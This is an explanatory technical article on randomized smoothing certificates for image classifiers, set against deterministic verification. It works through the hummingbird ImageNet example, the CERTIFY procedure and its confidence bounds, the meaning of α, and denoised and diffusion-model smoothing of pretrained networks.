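# What randomized smoothing certificates establish, compared with deterministic verification

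## Two kinds of robustness guarantee

A robustness certificate is a proof that no small change to a given input can alter a classifier's answer. Researchers began to look for such proofs after finding that accurate image classifiers could change their answers when a picture was altered too slightly for a person to notice. Deterministic verification analyses a neural network's arithmetic to prove robustness for the network itself. Randomized smoothing proves it for a different classifier, which takes a majority vote over the network's answers when random noise is added to the input. A program can usually only estimate this vote by sampling, so a smoothing certificate, unlike a deterministic one, comes with a small stated probability of being false.

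### Classifiers and adversarial perturbations

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph stored as a list of numbers, and returns one class from a fixed set. A neural network classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. If a photograph scores 0.55 for "panda", 0.30 for "gibbon" and 0.15 for all other classes combined, the network returns "panda", and it still returns "panda" after any change to the photograph that leaves the panda score highest.

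An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a classifier output a different class. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that moving the values in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, made the image network GoogLeNet classify it as a gibbon. The paper also explains why such small changes are enough. If a score is a weighted sum of n input values, moving each value by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight. With 150,000 values, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the shift is 10.5. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its effects on the score mostly cancel.

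The evidence for many early defences came from tests against known attacks, and stronger attacks then broke those defences. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that a failed attack shows only that this particular attack did not find an adversarial example. A certificate covers every change of a stated size, including changes no attacker has tried.

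### Measuring a change

Whether a change counts as small depends on the ruler. Take an input of just two numbers and a perturbation that adds 0.3 to one and subtracts 0.4 from the other. Three measures are in common use:

- The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The ℓ∞ norm keeps only the largest single change: 0.4.

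A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a chosen distance, called the radius, of one input. When each input consists of two numbers, the ℓ1 ball is a diamond, the ℓ2 ball is a circle and the ℓ∞ ball is a square. At radius 0.45, the perturbation above is inside the square but outside the circle and the diamond.

The choice of norm matters much more for photographs. Cohen and colleagues calculate that, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. The panda perturbation is spread much more thinly. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and changing each by one level out of 255 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.004 and an ℓ2 distance of about 1.5. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 1.0 would not cover this imperceptible change.

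### What a certificate states

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, write a certificate as a one-way implication. If the certification procedure returns 1 for a classifier f, an input x and a radius r, then

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the ball of radius r around x.

If the procedure returns 0, we can't conclude anything about robustness from that result. A certificate applies only to a specific function, input and set of changes. An ℓ2 certificate for one photograph doesn't cover the next photograph, a rotated copy that falls outside the ball, or another classifier, even one built from the same network. The certificate rules out a change of answer within the certified radius, R, but the nearest input that changes the answer may be farther away.

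The certificate for a very simple classifier can be worked out by hand. Suppose the classifier takes two numbers, a and b, and answers "yes" whenever the score 3a + 4b − 5 is positive. At a = 2, b = 1, the score is 5. The shortest straight-line distance to a point where the score is zero is 5/√(3² + 4²) = 1, so the ℓ2 certified radius is 1. The ℓ1 radius is 1.25, because the most effective attack changes only b, and each unit decrease in b lowers the score by 4. The ℓ∞ radius is 5/7, or about 0.71, because an attacker can change both numbers by the full radius at once.

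A robustness certificate does not show that the model's prediction is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that if a model is confidently wrong at some input, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, so every input gets a certificate that is worthless.

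Cullen and colleagues also point out that an image an attacker has already altered can have its own certificate, so a certificate is not evidence that an image is clean. But if the attacker moved the image a distance d and changed the answer, the original lies at distance d with a different answer, so any true certificate for the altered image must have a radius of d or less. A user who can assume that attackers move images by less than r, and who accepts only certificates of radius r or more, therefore gets the answer the original would have received, whether or not that answer is correct. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but their objection still holds when there is no known limit on how far the attacker can move an image.

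### Deterministic verification

*SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) formulates verifying a network at an input as a minimisation over the ball around that input. The quantity minimised is the margin, which is the score of the expected class minus the score of a rival class. If the smallest margin is positive for every rival, the network assigns the expected class to every input in the ball.

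Finding that minimum exactly is NP-complete for common networks and infeasible in practice for large ones, so many verifiers compute a provable lower bound instead. If the true smallest margin is 0.2, a verifier that computes a lower bound of 0.05 can issue the certificate, but one that computes a looser bound of −0.1 cannot, even though the network is equally robust in both cases.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a non-robust input. It is also complete if, given enough time, it settles every case, so that a refusal to certify means an adversarial input exists within the ball. The crude verifier above is sound but incomplete, so its refusal may mean that the network is not robust at this input or only that the bound is loose.

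### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing begins with any classifier f, the base classifier, and defines a second one, the smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is largest.

The noise added to each coordinate of the input is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. Suppose f returns "panda" on 80% of noisy copies of a photograph, "gibbon" on 15% and other classes on the rest. Then g(x) is "panda", with a top-class probability p_A of 0.80, even if f returns "gibbon" on the clean photograph.

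The vote is stable because the noisy copies form a cloud around the photograph, and when someone shifts the photograph slightly, the cloud still overlaps most of its old position. The share of the cloud on which f returns "panda" can therefore change only by a limited amount, however erratic f is. If that share starts well above one half, it stays above one half for shifts up to some distance, which grows with σ and p_A. The argument doesn't depend on the network's internals, so one can smooth a model that is reachable only through a paid interface, whereas the verifiers of the previous section need the model's weights.

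For a neural network, though, no practical formula gives p_A. A program can only estimate it by running f on a finite number of noisy copies of the input and counting how often f returns class A.

If the coin lands heads in 80 of 100 tosses, its true chance of heads may be somewhat above or below 0.80. Only an overestimate could make a certificate wrong, so one computes a one-sided lower confidence bound, which exceeds the true chance with probability at most α. The bound is the chance of heads at which 80 or more heads in 100 tosses would have probability α. For α = 0.001 it is about 0.65. When all n tosses are heads, the bound is the n-th root of α, because a coin with chance p gives n heads in a row with probability pⁿ. With the same α, 100 heads out of 100 give a bound of 0.933, and 1,000 out of 1,000 give 0.993. Ten out of ten give 0.501, barely enough to show that the coin favours heads.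 Nine out of nine give 0.46, which is not enough, so a smoothing procedure would abstain, meaning it gives no certificate.

The probability α describes the rule before the tossing starts. Once the tosses are in, a particular bound is either right or wrong.

Randomized smoothing uses random samples to estimate p_A, the probability that f returns the leading class on a noisy copy of the input, and the resulting certificate fails with probability at most α. All of the uncertainty comes from this estimate, since the step from p_A to a radius is a theorem. Li, Xie and Li accordingly define probabilistic verification as a procedure that, on a non-robust input, withholds its certificate with probability at least 1 − α. *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on deterministic certificates, argues that even error rates below 0.1% rule smoothing out for security-critical uses that need an absolute guarantee. That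 follows if the guarantee must be absolute, but the real error rate can be far lower than α, because a false certificate requires both an unlucky sample and an answer that changes inside the overstated radius.

### Certified accuracy

Researchers compare methods by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate at a given radius. At radius zero, this equals ordinary accuracy. Suppose a verified network classifies 160 of 200 test images correctly, has a certificate of radius 0.5 for 120, and meets both conditions for 110. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 55%, and no attack within that radius can reduce its accuracy on the 200 images below 55%.

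For a smoothed classifier, researchers can count the inputs that the sampling procedure reports as correctly classified and certified, but not the inputs that are truly certifiable. A few of the reports may be false. Cohen and colleagues call the share of test inputs reported this way approximate certified accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they reached 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at 3.0.

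### Where smoothing came from

Two papers from 2017 used random noise as a defence without proving a guarantee. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues) added noise before each convolution layer and averaged the scores from several runs. Under one strong attack, its network kept 86% accuracy on small images, while an unprotected one fell below 10%. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (Cao and Gong) took a majority vote over random points in a small cube around the input. The first guarantee came from *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018). Differential privacy bounds how much one record in a database can influence a randomized computation. The paper treated an image's pixels as the records, which bounded how far a small change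 to the image could move the average scores. This gave the first certificates for a large ImageNet network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proved larger radii using the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Both results still understated the robustness of the vote. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues found the tight bound for Gaussian noise, meaning that no larger ℓ2 ball can be proved from the vote shares alone.

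### Reading a certificate

A smoothing certificate and a deterministic one can both consist of a class and a radius. What either guarantees depends on whether it certifies the network f, the ideal smoothed classifier g, or the deployed program, which answers from a finite sample.

The stated probability can also refer to different things. In the work of Cohen and colleagues, α limits the chance that one run of the procedure, on one input, issues a false certificate. Zargarbashi and colleagues use α to limit how often, averaged over future inputs, their lower-compute substitute accepts an answer that an attacker has flipped. This guarantee is weaker, but it reduces the certification step from 1,950 runs of the network per image to one.

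Anyone who deploys a classifier will certify thousands of inputs, so it also matters what the certificates establish about all of them together.

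## One photograph certified by random sampling

This example uses an ImageNet photograph of a hummingbird, with 224 by 224 pixels in three colours and every value between 0 and 1. Cohen and colleagues print such a photograph next to a copy with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5, which is half the range from black to white. A person can still make out the bird in the noisy copy. Their base classifier f is a ResNet-50, a common image network, which they trained on noisy photographs so that it could classify copies like this one. In this example, f returns "hummingbird" on 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies. That count is invented, but the procedure and settings are theirs.

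Gaussian noise defines the smoothed classifier g, and random sampling estimates its output. Because g is a fixed function determined by f and σ, its answer for the hummingbird never varies. Sampling only estimates that answer and the vote behind it. Drawing more noisy copies improves the estimate without changing g, whereas changing σ produces a different classifier with a different p_A. If someone found a way to compute p_A exactly, α would no longer be needed, but the noise would still be part of g's definition.

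### From a vote share to a radius

Suppose for the moment that the vote shares are known. Alongside p_A, the leading class's share, let p_B be the runner-up's. Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues states that g gives the same answer at x + δ as at x for every shift δ whose ℓ2 length is below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a draw falls below with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.841) ≈ 1, Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. When p is below 0.5, Φ⁻¹(p) is negative.

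The proof is easiest with two classes, "hummingbird" and "anything else". Shifting the photograph by δ shifts its cloud of noisy copies by δ. After the shift, g still returns "hummingbird" if f does so on more than half of the shifted cloud. But we only know the share of the original cloud on which f returns "hummingbird", p_A. We therefore look for the worst possible f, which is the classifier that returns "hummingbird" on the smallest share of the shifted cloud among all those that return it on a share p_A of the original.

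We can build this f one small region at a time. Labelling a region "hummingbird" raises the label's share of the original cloud, which has to reach p_A, and its share of the shifted cloud, which we want to keep low. The best regions are therefore those where the shifted cloud's density is lowest relative to the original's. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies along the direction of the shift. With σ = 0.5 and a shift of length 1, the ratio at distance t from the photograph along that direction is exp(4t − 2). It is 0.0025 one unit behind the photograph, 0.14 at the photograph, 1 at the halfway point and 7.4 at the shifted photograph.

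So the builder starts far behind the photograph and works forward, labeling regions "hummingbird" until their shares add up to p_A. These regions form a half-space bounded by a flat wall perpendicular to the shift, and everything beyond the wall gets the other class. Any other f with the same "hummingbird" share on the original cloud must replace some of the region behind the wall with region beyond it, where the ratio is higher, so its share on the shifted cloud can't be smaller. This argument is essentially the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful statistical test for distinguishing two distributions.

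The rest is measuring the distance to the wall. A share p_A of the original cloud lies behind it, so the wall stands σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the photograph. After a shift of length ‖δ‖, the share behind the wall is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

and this exceeds one half exactly when the shifted photograph has not yet reached the wall, that is, when

‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

If p_A were exactly 0.99 for the hummingbird, the worst-case decision boundary would be 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.163 away from the photograph. A shift of length 1 could then reduce the hummingbird's share of the vote from 99% to 63% at worst, so the smoothed classifier would still return "hummingbird".

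With more than two classes, the worst f has two boundaries. The leading class fills the space before the near boundary, the runner-up fills the space beyond the far one, and other classes may lie between them. As the noise cloud moves forward, the leading class loses votes and the runner-up gains them. R is the shift at which they have equal votes. When the runner-up gets all the votes the leading class doesn't, p_B = 1 − p_A and the general formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

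Cohen and colleagues also point to a more general result that other researchers published soon after theirs. For any class, Φ⁻¹(vote share) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance moved, which is 2 when σ = 0.5. At the hummingbird it starts at 2.326, and the answer can change only once it has fallen to zero. That takes a distance of at least 2.326/2 = 1.163, the same figure as before.

These formulas don't depend on the number of pixels, although a fixed ℓ2 radius is a weaker guarantee for a larger picture. A larger σ can make up for this. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise, so a smoothed classifier for small pictures can be adapted to pictures with twice the width and height by adding this averaging step in front of it and doubling σ. The votes stay the same and the radius doubles. This only keeps the guarantee equally strong,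 because the same visible change has twice the ℓ2 length in a picture with four times as many pixels.

### How tight the radius is

Theorem 2 shows that no larger radius follows from the vote shares alone. For any shift longer than R, there is a half-space base classifier with exactly these vote shares for which the shift changes g's answer.

For some classifiers, R is also the true distance at which the answer can change. The earlier two-number classifier, which answers "yes" when 3a + 4b − 5 is positive, has a true ℓ2 radius of 1 at (2, 1). With σ = 0.5, a noisy copy of that input stays on the "yes" side with probability Φ(2) = 0.977, so R = 0.5 × 2 = 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any two-class linear classifier, smoothing leaves the answers unchanged and Theorem 1 gives the exact distance to the boundary.

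For other classifiers, R can be far smaller than the true radius. Suppose the input is a single number, σ = 1, and f returns class B between −0.524 and 0.524 and class A everywhere else. At zero, A gets 60% of the votes, so R = 0.253. But an interval of that width contains at most 40% of the bell curve, wherever the curve is centred, so g returns A for every input and its true radius is infinite. Cohen and colleagues construct examples of this kind with R arbitrarily close to zero.

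Theorem 2 therefore describes the worst classifier compatible with the votes. The hummingbird network is very unlikely to be that classifier, so the nearest shift that changes its smoothed answer may lie well beyond R. Measuring more about f can certify some of that extra distance. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* keeps the same smoothed classifier but also estimates how quickly the vote share changes as the input moves (first-order information), and certifies significantly larger regions. In the one-number example, a tiny move from zero leaves the vote share almost unchanged. If f were a half-space, the share would drop at once, so the measured slope rules out the half-space.

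### The CERTIFY procedure

Cohen and colleagues' CERTIFY procedure replaces the unknown p_A with a lower bound. By Theorem 1, the resulting radius is smaller but still valid. The steps for the hummingbird are as follows.

1. Draw 100 noisy copies, run f on each, and take the most frequent answer as a guess at the leading class. Here it is "hummingbird".
2. Set those copies aside, draw 100,000 new ones, and count how many f labels "hummingbird". Here it is 99,000.
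3. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound on p_A with α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise return "hummingbird" with the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(bound).

The guess and the count come from separate copies because reusing the same ones can raise the chance of error above α. Suppose f were split evenly between two classes. Each class would then have a chance of up to α of getting so many votes by luck that its lower bound rises above one half. If the bound is computed for whichever class is ahead in those same votes, luck on either side can cause an error, and the chance of error can approach 2α. Fixing the class beforehand keeps it to at most α. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that a small pilot batch followed by a much larger one is still typical.

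The pilot batch can be small because a wrong guess usually makes CERTIFY abstain and doesn't add to the chance of a false certificate. If the guess from the 100 copies had not been the most probable class, its true probability would be at most one half. CERTIFY would then abstain after the large batch unless the bound on that probability came out too high, which has a chance of at most α.

Step 3 uses the lower bound from the coin tosses, called the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, where k is the number of votes and n the number of copies. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that Clopper–Pearson confidence intervals are the shortest possible without adding extra randomness.

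CERTIFY does not estimate the runner-up's share of the votes. It sets p_B to one minus the bound on p_A, which covers the worst case, where all remaining votes go to a single rival. Cohen and colleagues defend this by observing that most of the remaining votes do tend to go to one class. However, the method can miss a valid certificate when the leader has less than half the votes. With 45% for the leader and 20% for the runner-up, Theorem 1 gives a radius of 0.36σ, but CERTIFY would abstain. Voráček instead split α between a bound on p_A and a bound on p_B, which raised the average certified radius on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, from 0.50 to 0.61 at σ = 1.

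Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) attribute that figure to a single NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018, and calculate that certifying 50,000 photographs on it would take more than 1,500 hours. Faster hardware shortens the time, but each photograph still requires 100,100 network runs.

### The hummingbird's certificate

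With 99,000 votes out of 100,000 and α = 0.001, the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.98899. Since Φ⁻¹(0.98899) = 2.290, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.290 = 1.145. An exact p_A of 0.99 would have given 1.163, so the finite sample reduces the radius by 0.018, or about 1.5%.

If α were set to one in a billion before sampling, a million times stricter, the same votes would give a bound of 0.98799 and a radius of 1.128. This stricter α reduces the radius by another 0.017.

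Reducing the allowed failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a billion shrinks the certified radius only slightly, because vote counts from 100,000 independent copies cluster tightly around their expected value and larger deviations quickly become very unlikely. If p_A were 0.98899, a count of 99,000 or more would turn up in one run out of a thousand. If p_A were a tenth of a percentage point lower, the same count would turn up in one run out of a billion. This also limits how wrong an unlucky certificate is likely to be. A run has a one-in-a-billion chance of issuing a radius of 1.145 when the true p_A supports only 1.128.

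Cohen and colleagues varied α on ImageNet at σ = 0.25 and found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to it. If an error rate of 0.1% is too high for security-critical work, one can therefore lower α with little loss of certified accuracy, though not to exactly zero.

### Why large radii need many samples

The certified radius is largest when the vote is unanimous. If the classifier labels all n copies "hummingbird", the Clopper–Pearson bound is α^(1/n), as it was for n heads in a row. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.999931 and the radius is 3.81σ. Lowering α to one in a billion reduces the bound to 0.999793 and the radius to 3.53σ. At σ = 0.5, the two radii are 1.91 and 1.77.

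No photograph can get a larger radius from that many copies, even if f returns "hummingbird" for every possible input and the true radius is infinite. A unanimous vote of 100,000 shows only that the other classes hold less than about 0.007% of the cloud, which is the share that a wall 3.81σ away would cut off. Lowering α shrinks the radius more here than it did with 99,000 votes, by about 7% instead of 1.5%, because far out on the bell curve a small difference in probability corresponds to a large difference in distance.

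The results of Cohen and colleagues show this ceiling. At σ = 0.5, their approximate certified accuracy on ImageNet is 29% at a radius of 1.5 and zero at 2.0, just past the limit of 1.91. At σ = 1.0, the limit doubles and certified accuracy at 2.0 is 19%. But more noise makes the photographs harder to classify, and ordinary accuracy drops from 57% to 44%.

The alternative is to keep σ and draw more copies, but the number needed rises steeply with the radius because the tail of the bell curve shrinks faster and faster with distance. With α = 0.001, a radius of 1σ takes 40 unanimous votes, 2σ takes about 300, 3σ about 5,100, 4σ about 218,000 and 5σ about 24 million. (Cohen and colleagues give roughly 100,000 for 4σ, which is the right order of magnitude.) At their speed of 110 seconds per 100,100 runs, a 5σ certificate for one photograph would take more than seven hours.

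The number of unanimous votes needed to certify a given radius is proportional to the logarithm of 1/α. Lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a billion triples that logarithm, so certifying the same radius takes three times as many noisy copies. Raising the radius from 3σ to 4σ at a fixed α takes 43 times as many.

Much smaller samples can be enough to certify modest radii. The table gives the certified radius at σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001 for two levels of agreement among the copies.

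| Noisy copies | Radius with 99% of votes | Radius with all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.675 | 0.750 |
| 1,000 | 0.989 | 1.232 |
| 10,000 | 1.106 | 1.599 |
| 100,000 | 1.145 | 1.906 |
| No sampling error | 1.163 | unlimited |

At 99% agreement, a thousand copies give 86% of the radius that a hundred thousand give. Under a unanimous vote they give only 65%, because then only the sample size limits the radius. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, report that on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, one or two orders of magnitude fewer copies commonly reduces the radius by about 20% at the same α. They derive a rule of thumb that the loss is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of copies.

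The time saved by using fewer noisy copies matters most when each run of the model is slow. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) added noise to the picture in a prompt to LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. A second language model sorted the replies into two classes, harmful and harmless. The average certified radius with 100 copies was about half that with 10,000. On four A100 graphics cards, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds, compared with about 1.6 seconds for a single ordinary reply.

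Park and colleagues go further and avoid random sampling for new photographs. They train a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean photograph, measure how much it tends to overestimate on a separate set of photographs, and subtract a safety margin. Certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling, and the computation saved makes up for the training after about 100,000 photographs. However, the guarantee is weaker. CERTIFY's guarantee holds for each photograph separately, however unusual, while the failure probability here is an average over photographs drawn from the same source as those used to set the margin, so an unusual photograph could have a much higher chance of error.

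### What α means for one photograph

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α over the randomness in CERTIFY, if it returns a class and a radius, g predicts that class everywhere within that radius of the photograph. An abstention counts as a success because it can't be false. The photograph, the network, σ and the number of copies are fixed, and only the noise draws vary. If someone ran CERTIFY on the hummingbird a million times with fresh noise, the expected number of false certificates would be at most 1,000. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to the image fingerprints used to recognise altered copies of known pictures, also states its confidence level as a probability over the certification samples.

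The user must fix α and the number of copies before sampling begins. Suppose the first 100,000 copies give a disappointing radius, and the user draws another 100,000 and keeps the better result. Each attempt can be wrong with probability up to α, so the result kept can be wrong with probability nearly 2α. Voráček notes that the first attempt already uses up the allowed probability of error.

His remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of slightly looser bounds that all hold at once with probability at least 1 − α, so a user can check after every copy and stop at any time. This suits users who only need to know whether a photograph reaches a particular radius. On CIFAR-10, his method used an average of 531 copies to decide this for a radius of 0.5, compared with 1,976 for an earlier method that checks at a few preset sample sizes.

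The 0.1% next to the certificate is not the share of pictures inside the ball that are adversarial. If the hummingbird's certificate is true, no picture in the ball changes the answer of g, and if it is false, α gives no indication of how many do. The noisy copies that CERTIFY samples practically all lie far outside the ball, because noise of σ = 0.5 on 150,528 values has a typical ℓ2 length of about 194, while the ball has a radius of 1.145. The 1,000 copies that f labelled as something else are minority votes against "hummingbird", not adversarial examples within the certified radius.

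CERTIFY does not use the correct label, so α = 0.001 does not mean that the classifier errs 0.1% of the time. At σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier labelled only 57% of their ImageNet test photographs correctly.

Once CERTIFY has issued this certificate, the bound is either right or wrong, as with the coins, so it would be a mistake to say that this particular certificate has a 0.1% chance of being false. Voráček remarks that confidence intervals guarantee nothing about an individual estimate after the fact.

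Two extreme photographs show the difference. On one, f returns the leading class with a probability above 0.999931. Even a unanimous vote can't raise the bound past that value, so the chance that sampling error produces a false certificate is zero rather than 0.1%. On the other, f is split exactly evenly between two classes, and no positive radius is correct because the slightest shift can change which class is more likely. CERTIFY abstains on this photograph in at least 999 runs out of 1,000 on average, consistent with α, but every certificate it does issue is false.

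CERTIFY does not give the probability that this particular certificate for the hummingbird photograph is correct. Calculating it would require knowing how often each kind of photograph comes up, which CERTIFY does not take into account.

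## A pretrained network wrapped in noise, and what this says about the network

Cohen and colleagues trained the network behind the hummingbird's certificate on noisy photographs. Most image classifiers in use have had no such training, and smoothing them directly achieves very little. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) ran CERTIFY on an unmodified standard ResNet-50, and its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 4% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues explain that strong noise changes photographs so much that the distributions of clean and noisy ones hardly overlap. A network trained on clean photographs has therefore not been trained on anything like the noisy copies it has to classify, so p_A is small.

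Retraining a large network is expensive, and customers of a paid image service can't retrain its network at all. The alternative is to leave the network unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it, a second network that removes the noise. The resulting certificates are valid, and a strong denoiser and classifier together certify more photographs at small radii than noise training did. Their implications for the original network are a separate question.

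### A denoiser in front of the classifier

A denoiser D takes a noisy picture and returns a cleaner one of the same size, which the pretrained network h then classifies. The base classifier is now f(z) = h(D(z)), and the smoothed classifier g takes its majority vote as before.

Theorem 1 assumes nothing about f, so it also covers a denoiser followed by a classifier, and CERTIFY needs no changes. A poor denoiser lowers p_A, and therefore the radius, but it can't invalidate the guarantee.

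Earlier defences also cleaned pictures before classifying them, but they tried to remove the attacker's perturbation, and stronger attacks broke those defences. D's task is easier because it only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added.

Salman and colleagues trained their denoisers in two ways. The first minimises the squared difference between D's output and the clean picture. The second penalises D whenever h's prediction on the denoised picture differs from its prediction on the clean one. The second method needs access to h's weights, so for a network with hidden weights they trained D against similar public networks, and most of the benefit carried over. Using both methods in turn, they raised the ResNet-50's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33% with access to the weights and to 31% without. The denoisers with the better certificates left strange artefacts in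 the pictures, so the pictures that work best for h are not quite the ones that look cleanest to a person.

*Denoised Smoothing* also tests its method on four commercial services whose models are secret: Azure, Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition and Clarifai. The test certified 100 random ImageNet pictures at σ = 0.25, and the budget allowed only 100 noisy copies of each. Denoising improved on plain smoothing for all four services. With so few copies, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 0.375 at α = 0.001. Each percentage point of certified accuracy is a single picture, so the test is too small to rank the services. It does show that query access is enough to certify predictions. However, a provider can replace its model without notice, and old certificates then apply to a model that customers can no longer query.

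### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) observed in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* that diffusion models were already excellent denoisers. A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it in many steps, so its developers train it to recover clean pictures from noisy ones across a wide range of noise levels.

The only technical difficulty is a change of scale. A diffusion model takes input of the form √s · picture + √(1 − s) · noise, where s is between 0 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation 1. A smoothing copy, which is x plus noise of standard deviation σ, has this form after multiplication by √s if σ² = (1 − s)/s. For the hummingbird, σ = 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 becomes σ = 1 on the model's scale from −1 to 1, so s = 1/2. The program multiplies the noisy copy by 0.71, runs the diffusion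 model once, and passes the result to the classifier.

Running the model once works better than the full generation process, which adds fresh noise at every step and fills in sharp details that the original photograph lacked. The single estimate is blurry but mostly faithful to the photograph. A more elaborate sampler that adds no fresh noise did better still, raising one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy at σ = 1.0 from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needs 35 runs of the denoiser per copy.

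For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT, a 305-million-parameter classifier that labels 88.6% of clean photographs correctly. They retrained neither model. On 1,000 randomly chosen test photographs with 10,000 noisy copies each, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 71.1%, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. The table compares this with the ResNet-50 results of Salman and colleagues, who also used 10,000 copies. All the figures are approximate certified accuracies, each at the best noise level for its radius.

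| Classifier on ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no denoiser | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-50, custom denoiser, weights hidden | 31% | 12% | 4% |
| ResNet-50, custom denoiser, weights available | 33% | 14% | 6% |
| ResNet-50 trained on noisy photographs | 52% | 39% | 29% |
| BEiT, diffusion denoiser | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% |

The diffusion wrapper has an advantage only at small radii. The best specially trained classifier is already ahead at 1.5, with 39.8%, and at 3.0 it reaches 23.4%, compared with 13.1% for the wrapper. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under very heavy noise the diffusion model draws features of the wrong class. The wrapper also lowers ordinary accuracy, from BEiT's 88.6% to 82.8% at σ = 0.25 and 60.0% at σ = 1.0.

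On CIFAR-10 they certified all 10,000 test pictures, using 100,000 noisy copies of each. At 825 copies per second on one A100 graphics card, that takes about two weeks per noise level. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 63.0%. Some of this came from pretraining the classifier on a much larger collection, since a smaller classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached 55.7%. Briefly retraining the smaller classifier on denoised pictures raised its accuracy to 63.8%, but it was then no longer an off-the-shelf network.

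Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, point out that the denoised picture equals the clean picture plus σ times the error in the diffusion model's estimate of the noise. The classifier therefore receives pictures unlike those it trained on, and on 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures the discrepancy grew with σ. Their remedy, which requires changing h, is to search for noise that makes the classifier's error as large as possible and train the classifier on the resulting pictures. They report the best certified accuracy to that date on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

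Other papers kept the wrapper and changed the parts around it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still builds its base classifiers from diffusion denoisers, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) steers many denoising steps toward a better picture while preserving a certificate, and *Beyond Classification* (2025) tests the wrapper on tasks other than labelling. The main complaint about this approach is that it is slow. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) uses a pretrained network's internal representation of a picture instead of a diffusion model, and reports running 9 to 12 times faster than the top diffusion pipelines on ImageNet.

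### The network inside the wrapper

Salman and colleagues state explicitly that their method makes the combination of denoiser and classifier robust without changing the classifier h. Every perturbation that fooled h on its own therefore still does. Carlini and colleagues remark that undefended modern classifiers often have close to 0% accuracy under attack at radius 0.5. Their wrapped BEiT is certified at that radius for 71.1% of photographs.

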